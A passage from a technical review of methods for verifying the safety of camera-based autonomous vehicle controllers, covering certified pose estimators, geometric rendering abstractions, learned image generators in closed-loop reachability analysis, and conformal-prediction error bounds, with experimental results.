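Santa Cruz and colleagues also compared the network with classical estimators, which find known points of the target in the image and solve equations for the pose. The table shows the results for one that combines IPPE, a solver for flat targets, with RANSAC, a procedure that discards inconsistent points. The comparison covered 20,000 poses for the sign and 10,000 for the runway markings. The errors include only the poses for which a method returned an estimate inside the permitted region.

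| Target and estimator | Poses with an estimate | Median position error | Largest position error | Largest rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, certified network | 100% | 57.3 mm | 339.3 mm | 11.5° |
| Sign, IPPE with RANSAC | 83.7% | 3.7 mm | 119.4 mm | 66.5° |
| Runway, certified network | 100% | 127.7 mm | 1,613.3 mm | 17.8° |
| Runway, IPPE with RANSAC | 89.4% | 22.9 mm | 1,418.8 mm | 23.1° |

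When the classical method works, it estimates position much more accurately than the network. Its rotation errors on the sign are large because the sign's symmetry makes the corners indistinguishable. On the runway markings, it loses information when distant stripes merge in the image. A vehicle can detect and respond to a missing estimate, so the network's 100% is less of an advantage than it appears.

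The paper stresses that the sign's position bound is only 15.5% above the largest measured error. It also suggests combining the bound with a prediction of the vehicle's motion. The last image and the vehicle's speed place the camera within one region, the new image places it within another, and the true pose must lie where the two overlap. This could narrow the uncertainty over several images, but the team leaves this analysis to future work.

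### Noise, clutter and real images

All these figures assume a perfect image of the sign and nothing else. If up to n̄² pixels are wrong, the bound becomes

(δ + η)(L_decoder · L_encoder + 1) + L_encoder · n̄ + ε

The wrong pixels may be scattered or all in one place, since only their number matters. With 400 wrong pixels, n̄ is 20, and the published L_encoder would add only 3.3 mm. This is implausibly small, because at 0.1651 mm per unit, changing all 307,200 pixels could move the estimate by only 92 mm, while the estimates have to cover a range of about a metre. The constant presumably refers to rescaled outputs, in which case the noise term in millimetres would be larger.

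To handle other objects in view, the method divides the poses into cells. For each cell, a program combines all the images that the sign could produce into a mask and blanks out everything outside it before the encoder processes the image. The bound holds only if the clutter remaining inside the correct mask affects at most n̄² pixels, which is an assumption about the scene. Even then, several cells may return an estimate, and the theorem guarantees that one of them is within the bound but does not identify which. The paper acknowledges that a large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting can make more pixels wrong than the limit allows.

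The team tested this procedure with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel, while a motion-capture system measured the true pose. They collected the events into frames, averaged ten at a time and converted the result to black and white. The camera recorded 1,320 frames of the runway model among other objects. The paper presents twelve of them, with errors inside the certified bounds. But the camera's position varied only within a square 20 cm across. Any estimate inside that square would be within 29 cm of the truth, so an error was very unlikely to exceed a bound of 203.3 cm. The test does show that the masks can remove clutter from real images.

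### Writing the camera as part of the network

An earlier method avoids estimation error because the controller it verifies does not estimate the state. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, study a landing aircraft whose network turns camera images directly into pitch commands. They represent the camera as a ReLU network and connect it to the controller's network. An ordinary network verifier can then take a range of aircraft states and prove bounds on the resulting commands.

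Perspective is hard to model with a ReLU network, because an object's size in the image depends on dividing by its distance, which a ReLU network cannot do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's state by the places where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, plus one product of those coordinates. With these inputs, weighted sums and sign comparisons are enough to test whether the runway edge crosses the side of a pixel. The test takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 per edge for an image of 16 by 16 pixels. The network still cannot exactly match a digital camera, because its output is continuous and cannot jump from 0 to 1.

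They divided the states into 4,096 regions. For each region, the aircraft's dynamics determine how far the network's command may differ from its command at the region's centre without making the aircraft unsafe, and the verifier checks that the network stays within that limit. Each region took 76 seconds on average to check, so checking them all in sequence would take three and a half days. Analysing the aircraft's motion took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds for each limit they tried. They report that the network is safe, but the analysis covers only 20 steps of a tenth of a second, or about 50 m of flight. The image contains two lines and no noise, and the computation required grows with the number of pixels.

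### Regions with identical images

The jumps that invalidate the Lipschitz argument can also make a proof easier. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues divide space into image-invariant regions, sets of camera positions that produce the same image. The network gives the same output throughout such a region, so running it once per region is enough, whatever the network's size and structure.

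They represent the scene as coloured triangles. In their camera model, the image depends only on which pixel each corner falls into. For a corner at sideways position x₀ and distance z from a camera at x_p, the pixel column is a if

a ≤ l(x₀ − x_p) / (w z) < a + 1

where l is the focal length and w the width of a pixel. The camera can therefore move sideways through a range of wz/l before the corner changes column. With their focal length of 35 mm and 49 pixels across a sensor 25 mm wide, a corner 10 m away stays in the same column over 15 cm. An invariant region is the set of positions where every corner in the scene stays in its pixel, so it shrinks as the scene gains corners.

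The program splits a small cube of starting positions into invariant regions, runs the network on one image from each, and moves each region according to the resulting command. It repeats these steps on the moved regions until they all reach the target or one hits an obstacle. Similar regions could also give an error bound for a network that estimates position. The estimate would be constant across each region, so the error would be largest at one of the region's corners.

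Habeeb and colleagues tested the method on a model of a drone that follows a road between trees. The drone always faces the same way, and its network chooses between left, straight and right. The starting cubes were mostly 1 cm wide, and the target was 9.5 m ahead. The program proved safety in 54 seconds for a scene with 36 edges, but timed out after 30 minutes for one with 66. A second version groups the regions that lead to the same command and moves them together. It proved safety for the 66-edge scene in 4 minutes and for one with 636 edges in 28 minutes. For the largest scene, with 786 edges, the researchers had to reduce the starting volume to a quarter of its size.

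A real street has far more than 786 edges, so Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, compute one interval image for a whole region of positions instead of looking for identical images. The interval image gives each pixel a range of red, green and blue values wide enough to include every image from the region. A network verifier then determines which commands are possible, and the program follows each of them. If a path hits an obstacle, the program traces it back and splits the region to check whether a real trajectory could follow it.

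An interval image also includes images that no camera position could produce. If the edge of a white line may fall in either of two columns, each pixel between them can be dark or white independently of the others, so the interval image includes lines with jagged edges. Allowing these extra images lets the method handle scenes with tens of thousands of edges.

### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

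Someone still has to build the triangle model of the scene. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Gaussian splats, which reconstruct a scene from photographs as a cloud of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. To draw an image, a program projects the blobs onto the image, calculates how strongly each one covers each pixel, and blends their colours from front to back. The method computes upper and lower limits on every pixel's colour for all camera poses in a given range by passing linear bounds through each of these steps, much as a neural network verifier passes them through layers.

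Two of the steps needed new methods. The strength of a blob at a pixel depends on the inverse of a matrix, and ordinary bounds on a matrix inverse become very loose when the matrix is close to having no inverse. Li and colleagues approximate the inverse by a series around a central value and add a limit on the remainder. Blending requires sorting the blobs by distance, but their order is uncertain when the camera's position is uncertain. Bounds that allow for every order can count the same blob several times. The team therefore compares the blobs in pairs to determine which is in front, and this gives the same image without sorting. In an example with three blobs, the upper limit on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

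The limits provably contain every image the program could draw from the given range of poses. The largest scene, a simulated airport, has about 878,000 blobs, and bounding an image of 160 by 160 pixels took 20 minutes. On a city scene, the new program took under two minutes, compared with 26 for the interval-image method. It also allows the camera to turn, which the older method does not.

The limits are often loose, however. On a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart, the average gap between a pixel's upper and lower colour limits was 0.64 for the airport, with the camera's position uncertain by 0.5 units in each direction. Sampled images differed by only 0.07. In most of the tests, the limits allowed at least one pixel to have almost any colour. Splitting the range of poses narrows the gap but takes longer. For a scene with pine trees, going from 100 parts to 200 reduced the average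 gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes. These experiments give limits only for the images. To get an error bound, an engineer would have to pass those limits through a perception network, and such wide colour ranges would probably give a very wide range of estimates.

A reconstruction can look realistic and still differ from the real scene. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* describes whether such reconstructions are sound stand-ins for the real scene as an open question. There is some evidence that simulation results transfer to reality. Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track. The survey by Mitra and colleagues classifies the environment in the geometric methods as deterministic, meaning that the scene does not vary at random.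 A proof for one street on a clear day does not cover the same street in rain, or after someone parks a lorry there.

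## Verifying the whole loop with a learned image generator

When a scene is too complicated to describe by its geometry, an engineer can train a neural network to produce the images instead. This generator, G, takes the state x and a short list of further numbers z, which cover whatever else affects the picture, and returns an image. It replaces the camera in the equation for one turn of the closed loop:

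next state = D(x, C(G(x, z)))

As before, C computes a command from the image and D describes how the vehicle moves. Every term on the right is now a formula or a network with known weights, so a program can compute the reachable set of the whole loop. The engineer chooses a range for z, and the program finds every state the vehicle could reach if the generator were given any z in that range at each step. If none of those states is unsafe, the vehicle in the model is safe.

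This calculation needs no separate error bound because the program computes how the perception network's errors on the generated images affect the vehicle's motion. A large but harmless error therefore does not invalidate the proof. The guarantee still holds only under a condition, which is now that the generator can produce every image the real camera will deliver. Researchers call such a generator a surrogate for the camera.

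### The first generators

Katz and colleagues introduced the method for the taxiing aircraft. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second, trained against it, learns to distinguish them from real ones. The training set contained 10,000 images from a single 200 m stretch of runway. Two numbers, z, represented the variation between images at the same position and heading, mainly whether a painted dash of the centreline was in view. The team then trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, because the verifier could not handle the original.

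Joining this generator to the perception network gives a network that takes four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A verifier computed the smallest and largest possible steering angle for each of the 16,384 cells of the state space, and a program worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. For an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline. The analysis was inconclusive for some states near the runway's edge in which the aircraft points outwards.

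Cai and colleagues added a harder test problem, in which a car must stop before it hits a stationary car ahead. The state is the distance d, up to 60 m, and the speed v, up to 30 m/s. One network estimates d from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and another computes a braking command u between 0 and 1 from that estimate and the true speed. Every twentieth of a second the state changes by

d ← d − 0.05 v

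v ← v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

so the car slows at 2.53 m/s² without any command and at 7.93 m/s² under full braking. It is safe if v reaches zero before d does. A grid divides the states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

### How over-approximation grows from step to step

A program usually cannot compute a reachable set exactly, so it computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. The excess is called over-approximation, and it compounds in a loop because each step starts from the enlarged set from the previous step.

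Suppose a vehicle is a distance p from the centre of its lane, and at every step the controller moves it back by 0.5p. If p starts between 1 and 2 m, it is between 0.5 and 1 m after one step. But a program might first compute the range of corrections, 0.5 to 1 m, and then subtract it from the range of p. This gives 0 to 1.5 m, because the program also combines the smallest p with the largest correction. The next step gives −0.75 to 1.5 m. The true range halves in width at every step while the computed range grows by half, so after ten steps the true range is 1 mm wide and the computed range is 58 m wide.

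Cai and colleagues avoid this by treating the generator, the controller and the vehicle's motion as one large function, so that the program keeps track of which correction belongs to which position. The computed set is still too large, because after each step the program rounds the reachable set up to whole cells. For example, a car almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s would stop within 3 cm even without a braking command. In one step, though, it might cross into the next cell while still moving slightly. The program then adds that whole cell, including states in which the car is at the near edge and moving at the full 0.3 m/s, from which it might cross into the cell after that. This repeats until the computed set reaches the obstacle.

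Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they analyzed the loop one step at a time. They then unrolled the loop, joining several steps into one larger network and rounding only at the end. Over two steps, even light braking stops the slow car before the program rounds. They proved 384 cells safe with two-step unrolling and 2,669 with three-step unrolling. Simulations had found a collision in 3,463 other cells, which left 3,868, or 38.7%, undecided.

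A less responsive controller was easier to verify. When the car updated its braking 5 times a second instead of 20, it was unsafe in slightly more cells, but the three-step method left only 3.5% undecided because the car moved further between roundings. Unrolling is also slow. For the taxiing aircraft, the final reachable set filled 240 cells with two-step unrolling and 661 with the original method, but going from one step to two raised the computing time from 51 hours to almost 4,000.

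### Condition variables with a physical meaning

The numbers z in a GAN have no units, so nobody can say which weather or lighting a range of z represents. Researchers also tend to narrow the range for convenience. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with z between −1 and 1 but verified only −0.8 to 0.8, because it often produced flawed images near the ends. The braking GAN has four such numbers, drawn during training from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. A random draw would put all four in that range about four times in a billion, so the proofs cover little more than one image per distance.

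Akinwande and colleagues replace z with measurable quantities. They call their generator a stochastic world model, where a world model is a network that learns to produce what a machine would observe. Their model for colour images has one condition variable, the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. An operator can compare the range of altitudes a proof covers with the declared operating conditions, which is impossible with an unlabelled range of z.

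The network builds the picture from the state, starting from a grid of 4 by 4 and doubling it to 32 by 32. Near the end, the sun's altitude changes each channel h of the picture to

γ(z) h + β(z)

where training determines the two linear functions γ and β. The state thus controls where things appear and the sun controls how bright they are and in what colour. This arrangement probably suits overall brightness better than shadows, which change shape as the sun sinks.

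The images came from 240 drives in one town of the driving simulator CARLA, divided between training and testing, with a fixed sun altitude for each drive. The finished model has 28,591 parameters and takes about 30 seconds to train. The proof allows the sun's altitude to change at every step, so the car must stay safe even if the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. This requirement is stricter than reality, but the proof doesn't cover rain, fog or other towns because the model doesn't include them.

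### Five analyses in sequence

Akinwande and colleagues apply several analyses in turn, because no single one can decide every cell with a reasonable amount of computation. They begin with falsification, searching for failures by simulation. For each cell, a program runs the loop from 5,000 random combinations of starting state and conditions. If the car hits the obstacle, the program repeats that run with higher-precision arithmetic and marks the cell unsafe if the collision still occurs.

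For each remaining cell, forward analysis then bounds the states the car could reach, one step at a time, for up to 11.9 seconds, which is just long enough for a car at 30 m/s to stop without a braking command. If the bounds show that every car starting in the cell stops in time, the cell is safe. If the bounds are too loose to show this, the program adjusts the slopes of the lines that enclose each ReLU and splits the cell into up to 36 parts, or 144 for three difficult cells. The cell then counts as safe only if all its parts are safe.

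Akinwande and colleagues next use symbolic analysis, their name for unrolling, and then backward analysis, which starts from the collision instead of the starting cell. Backward analysis computes a set that contains every state from which the car could still hit the obstacle. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step lie wholly outside this set, no car from the cell can crash. Forward bounds widen as the steps add up, so comparing them with the backward set partway through can prove safety where a full forward run fails.

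The table shows how many cells each analysis decided. The grayscale column uses the GAN that Cai and colleagues released, and the colour column uses the new world model.

| Analysis | Verdict | Grayscale | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | Unsafe | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | Safe | 2,208 | 305 |
| Refinement | Safe | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | Safe | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | Safe | 3,774 | 4,216 |
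| None | Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

In grayscale, the procedure decided all 10,000 cells: 6,536 were safe and 3,464 unsafe. The generator and controller were the same as before, so the improvement is due to the procedure. It took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), about 880 of them on the last fifth of the cells. The 2,669 cells that the earlier method had proved safe took less than 10 GPU-hours. The earlier method consisted entirely of unrolling, but here unrolling decided only three cells, and Akinwande and colleagues do not know why.

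For colour images, the procedure had classified 4,677 cells as safe and 3,498 as unsafe after 550 GPU-hours. Another 1,825 were undecided, 1,822 of them because the procedure had not yet analysed them. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They could not make a comparison with the older colour GAN because its verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre processor.

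### What a safe or unsafe cell means

One collision is enough to mark a whole cell unsafe, even if the car would stop in time from other states in the cell. This keeps doubtful states out of the safe region.

Some cells would be unsafe with any perception module. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 m to stop under full braking, so a car 15 m from the obstacle will hit it. By the equations above, a collision is unavoidable in nearly a third of the grid's area, which accounts for most of the 3,464 unsafe cells.

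A safe verdict covers every state in the cell and every image the generator can produce within the chosen range. The verdict has a small numerical gap because the program computes its bounds with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim to have excluded rounding errors.

### Accuracy against ease of proof

The perception network in the released colour benchmark has attention layers, which are hard to verify. The colour results above instead use a simpler convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. To measure how much attention layers hinder verification, Akinwande and colleagues spent about 10 GPU-hours verifying each of three networks on the same part of the colour grid.

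| Perception network | Parameters | Average error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 38.4 cm | 120 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 38.3 cm | 55 |
| Released attention network | 1.73 million | 16.6 cm | 10 |

The first two networks are about equally large and equally accurate, so attention itself seems to halve the number of proofs. The released network is more than twice as accurate as the convolutional one but allows only a twelfth as many proofs. An engineer who wants a complete proof today would have to fit the car with the worse distance estimator, which misjudges distances by 22 cm more on average. The proof would still account for how those errors affect the braking.

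Some proofs are still possible for networks with attention. With 10 braking updates a second, Cai and colleagues decided 92% of the cells for a colour GAN and an attention network, in about 3,600 hours of computing. The case that combines the released network with 20 updates a second is still open.

### How closely the generated images match real ones

No theorem relates the images from any of these generators to those a real camera would produce. Researchers instead measure how closely the generated images resemble recorded ones, and in both test problems the recorded images come from simulators.

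Akinwande and colleagues compare each test image with the image the generator produces for the same state. They measure the root-mean-square pixel error, on a scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. The table gives the result for the best world model in each case.

| Images | Pixel error, GAN | Pixel error, world model | Similarity, GAN | Similarity, world model |
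|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.849 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | 0.186 | 0.167 | 0.449 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | 0.191 | 0.118 | 0.489 | 0.823 |

The world models do better in every row, but the braking comparison favours them because they were trained on drives like those in the test, while nobody outside Cai's team knows which images the GANs were trained on. Their advantage on the taxiing images is more convincing, because the GAN's training data included the test images and it still did worse.

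The complete grayscale result is for the GAN with a similarity of 0.449, so the most thorough proof covers some of the least realistic images. Julian and colleagues drove the taxiing aircraft off the pavement with disturbances of at most 0.028 per pixel, which is less than even the best generator's typical error of 0.032. A generator's errors probably do less damage than those disturbances, which were chosen to mislead the network. But a small pixel error is not enough to show that the network would respond to the real image as it does to the generated one.

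A generator can also produce realistic images and still leave out whole kinds of scene. Katz and colleagues therefore measure recall, the share of recorded images that have a generated image close to them. For each training image, a verifier finds the nearest image that the generator can produce for the same state. The distance is 1 if a single pixel differs by the full range from black to white, or if smaller differences add up to the same amount. Measuring recall showed that one of their two small generators produced only views of the gaps between painted dashes. Julian and colleagues had found the perception network easiest to mislead at those gaps.

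However, recall is measured only on the recorded images, so a generator trained on one stretch of runway in one kind of weather can have high recall without representing any other stretch or weather. The proof also covers only the generated images, not the recorded images near them. Katz and colleagues suggest adding pixel noise to the generated images in future proofs. If the noise bound were as large as the distance from a recorded image to the nearest generated one, the proof would cover the recorded image too, but the resulting bounds would be much wider.

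A result closer to a theorem exists for the vehicle's motion. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and design a controller that, with high confidence, tolerates this difference. Their bound doesn't cover the difference between the simulator and the real machine, so transfer to the real machine remains an assumption.

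The lack of a theorem matters less for unsafe cells than for safe ones, because an engineer can replay a collision in the full simulator to see whether it still happens, but there is no particular run to replay for a safe verdict. Engineers can also look for failures without a generator. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) took images directly from the flight simulator at about a million grid points and computed which of these starting points would lead the taxiing aircraft off the runway. This let them use full colour images and a larger network. They found that the network failed near the runway's edges when the aircraft pointed outwards, because little of the runway was in view. The calculation estimates the controller's behaviour between grid points, so it can reveal failures but cannot prove that there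 are no others.

### Generators without condition variables

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) leave out z, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. Training penalises differences between the generated and recorded images, with extra weight on the dark pixels that usually show the important objects. It also penalises any difference between the commands the controller computes from the two images. This second penalty addresses the weakness of pixel measures, but it ties the generator to one controller, so an engineer who retrains the controller may have to retrain the generator too.

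In a revised version of the paper, Geng and colleagues compared this model with a GAN on four small control tasks, using the same verifier and the same starting cells. The model's reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times smaller than the GAN's. Part of that gain comes from covering less visual variation, because a model with one image per state represents only one lighting condition and one background. Akinwande and colleagues make this objection, and it applies to any vehicle that works outdoors. The objection is weaker when the model is compared with the older GAN proofs for braking, because their range of z is so narrow that they also cover almost no variation.

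Even without z, the generator and controller caused 67% to 78% of the over-approximation, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest, according to Geng and colleagues. The generator and controller's share rose with the size of the starting cell, which suggests that splitting cells according to how much the image changes would reduce the over-approximation more than a better treatment of the motion would.

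In the first version of the paper, Geng and colleagues also tried to account for the difference between the generator's images and the camera's. They ran the loop twice from each random starting state, once with the simulator's images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest distance between the two paths. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on sample data into a bound for a new case, to calculate a distance that at least 95% of new runs should not exceed. Widening the reachable set by that distance turns a proof about generated images into a statement about the original loop, for starting states drawn in the same way.

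This step reduced the share of successful starting cells that the method could certify. The share fell only from 96% to 94% for a car climbing out of a valley, but from 93% to 65% for a swinging pendulum. For a cart balancing a pole, it fell from 85% to 13% because small differences between the images soon lead to large differences in the pole's angle. The revised version omits this step, and its certificates hold only for the loop with generated images. Geng and colleagues leave the transfer to the real system for future work.

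## Estimating an error bound from labelled data

An engineer without an exact model of the scene or a trusted image generator can measure the network's error on real images whose true states are known, then use statistics to bound its error on new images. This approach needs no model of the camera and works for networks of any size. The bound holds with a stated probability rather than with certainty, and only if the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones.

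### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about how the network works or how its errors are distributed. In the split version, the engineer trains the network on one part of the labelled data and keeps the rest for calibration. The calibration images must be separate because a network usually does better on images from its own training. The procedure has three steps:

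1. Run the network on the K calibration images and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Use the error in place ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the bound, where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 99 calibration errors and a target of 95%, the error bound is the 95th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that error is 62 cm, the bound is 62 cm, and at most four of the calibration errors exceed it.

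With the error on a new image added, the list has 100 entries. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the probability that it takes one of the first 95, and is therefore within the bound, is 95%. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), this probability is at most 1 − δ + 1/(K + 1), or 96% here, if the errors vary continuously, so that ties do not occur. The bound is then hardly larger than the target requires.

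With fewer than 19 calibration errors, the formula for 95% gives a position past the end of the list, so the bound is infinite. Error in the ground truth also increases the bound. If the instrument that measured the true positions can be wrong by 5 cm, the bound on the real error is 67 cm.

Hsieh and colleagues fixed a perception contract and then estimated how often the network satisfied it. With conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses how often the error bound must hold and then computes the bound from the data.

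### What the 95% refers to

The 95% is an average over both the new image and the choice of calibration images. Once the engineer has calculated 62 cm, the share of new images whose error is within that bound is fixed but unknown. With 99 calibration errors, about one calibration set in ten gives a bound that covers fewer than 92% of new images. With 999 errors, about one in ten gives a bound that covers fewer than about 94%.

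The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If one image in 25 is taken at dusk and the network is badly wrong on all of those, the bound can still hold for 95% of images overall while failing on every dusk image. An engineer who needs a bound for dusk has to calibrate on dusk images alone.

The argument about places in the list depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the K + 1 errors is equally probable. Errors drawn independently from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but errors from 99 consecutive frames of today's drive and one frame of tomorrow's are not. At 15 frames per second, the 99 frames cover less than seven seconds, so they share the same light and stretch of road, and their errors resemble each other more than they resemble the error from tomorrow's frame.

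### Covering a whole drive

A safety proof usually needs the error bound to hold at every step of a drive, not just on one image. The simplest way to ensure this is to add up the risks, since the probability that the bound fails at one or more steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step. If a drive has 200 steps and the total risk is 5%, each step may fail with a probability of 0.025%. A finite bound then requires (K + 1) × 0.00025 to be at least 1, where K is the number of separate drives. The engineer therefore needs at least 3,999 drives, each of which supplies one error for every step. With 3,999 drives, the bound at each step is the largest error that any of them produced there.

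Scoring whole drives avoids this. The engineer records only the largest error on each drive and applies the procedure to those scores. With 99 drives, the 95th smallest score bounds the error throughout a new drive of the same length with 95% probability. The steps within a drive can depend on each other in any way, because only the drives have to be exchangeable.

The drawback is that the worst moment of each drive determines the bound for all the others. If a network's error reaches 10 cm on straight roads and 80 cm at junctions, the bound is about 80 cm everywhere. The method also wastes labels, since 200 labelled images yield a single score.

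### The controller changes which images appear

Exchangeability also depends on which controller was driving when the calibration data were collected. Suppose an engineer calibrates a lane-keeping network while a simple controller drives, obtains an error bound of 62 cm, and then adds a safety filter with the same margin. The filter steers away from the lane's edge earlier than the simple controller did, so the camera records different images, and the network's errors on them may exceed 62 cm. If the engineer recalibrates with the filter running and changes the margin to match, the images change again.

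The engineer can avoid this circularity by choosing the margin before calibrating. For example, the engineer could build the filter with a margin of 80 cm, collect drives with that filter, and calculate the bound from them. If the bound is 80 cm or less, the margin is large enough for the controller that produced the data. Any later change to the controller requires new drives.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive With Confidence*, calibrate object detectors with a procedure that stays valid when the detector's output changes which states the robot visits. A simple way to get this kind of protection is to score each calibration scene by the largest error at any position the robot could take in it, so that no route through the scene can produce a larger error. The scenes must still be exchangeable, and using the worst position in each scene makes the bound wider.

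### An early controller with a conformal bound

In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) were among the first to use conformal prediction to bound perception error inside a controller. They calibrated separately at every point on a grid of states, using a simulator that could produce many noisy measurements of the same state, so the bound does not depend on which states the vehicle visits. To cover the states between grid points, they took the largest of the bounds and added an allowance based on the grid spacing and the Lipschitz constants of the sensor and the network. Santa Cruz and colleagues used a similar allowance for road signs. Yang, Pappas and colleagues then used the result as the error bound in a measurement-robust barrier function.

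The test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car in a corridor 1.5 m wide. A network estimated the car's position and direction from 64 lidar distances with random noise. With a target of 75%, the error bound was 0.34, and the filter used a margin of 0.35. The car stayed safe in 93% of 100 30-second runs with the robust filter, compared with 16% with a standard one.

However, the 75% guarantee applies only to the interval between two command updates. Over m intervals, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.75^m, which is less than 6% after ten. The car had to update its command before it could travel the difference between 0.35 and 0.34, which takes about 7 milliseconds at full speed. A 30-second run therefore has more than 4,000 intervals, and the guaranteed probability for the whole run is practically zero. A 95% guarantee for the run would need more than 80,000 measurements at every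 grid point. The evidence that the car was safe thus comes from the 100 runs, not from the theorem. Yang and colleagues also estimated the Lipschitz constants by sampling, which can underestimate them.

Later work has improved on this. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible states for each observation, and restricts the agent's actions accordingly. The paper illustrates the method on a system that guides aircraft along taxiways. Its conformal guarantee still applies to each observation separately. Two related papers from 2025 instead give a guarantee for an entire run, without needing a Lipschitz constant for the sensor, by scoring whole trajectories and letting the bound vary with the state.

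### Bounds that depend on the state

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) divides the states into regions and calculates an error bound for each. A trajectory's score in a region is its largest error there. Dividing the total risk among regions requires far fewer trajectories than dividing it among time steps, because there are far fewer regions. With seven regions and a total risk of 5%, the bound for each region may fail with a probability of about 0.7%, which requires at least 139 trajectories. Treating 90 time steps separately would require 1,799.

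They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine must build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley. The track is 1.8 units long. One network estimates the car's position from a 400 by 600 pixel greyscale image, and a second computes the engine's thrust from that estimate and the car's true speed. Blur in the images makes the position estimates much less accurate in some parts of the valley than in others.

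A program chooses the boundaries between regions by minimising

sum over all recorded states of 0.9^t × w × bound

where t is the time step at which the car was in that state and w is larger for regions that the car visits often. The factor 0.9^t gives early steps more weight, because an early widening of the reachable set carries over into all later steps. After 22 steps, a state counts only a tenth as much as at the start. The search uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate divisions, combines them and makes random changes.

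Waite and colleagues used 500 trajectories to choose the regions and 1,500 others to calculate the bounds. If they had used the same trajectories for both, the program could have drawn boundaries that suited those trajectories' errors, and a new trajectory would no longer have been exchangeable with them.

The tool Verisig then uses the bounds in a reachability analysis. At each step, it takes the set of possible positions, widens it by the region's bound to cover the possible estimates, and computes every command the controller could give in response. It then computes the next set from those commands and the equations of motion. If a set extends across a boundary between regions, Verisig has to follow each part separately with its own bound. As long as the errors stay within the bounds throughout the run, the true state stays within the computed sets, so the sets contain the whole trajectory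 with a probability of at least 95%.

With a single bound for the entire track, the widest reachable set measured 0.939, more than half the track's length. With seven regions chosen by the genetic algorithm, it measured 0.115. Seven regions of equal length gave 0.203, so the placement of the boundaries matters as well as their number. An earlier method, which uses a separate bound for each time step, gave 0.225. But the analysis with seven regions took about five times as long as the earlier method, because the sets often crossed boundaries.

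*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions and allows the acceptable risk to differ between regions, as long as the total stays at 5%. Where all errors are small, a region can have a very low acceptable risk without a much larger error bound, which leaves more of the total risk for regions where a few errors are very large.

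To save time, their program also merges similar branches of the analysis by grouping sets whose centres are close together and replacing each group with one set that encloses them all. The result remains sound, though the enclosing set may contain states that were in none of the original sets.

Their second test system was a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. A network and a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once, use 21 lidar distances to estimate the car's deviation from its path. The controller steers fully left or fully right. Most of the large errors occur near the corner. The table compares one of the best state-dependent results for each system with the time-based result that had the smallest total set size. Both methods aimed for 95% coverage, measured as the share of 2,000 test runs in which every error stayed within its bound.

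| System and type of bound | Total size of reachable sets | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Mountain Car, state-dependent | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Racing car, time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |
| Racing car, state-dependent | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |

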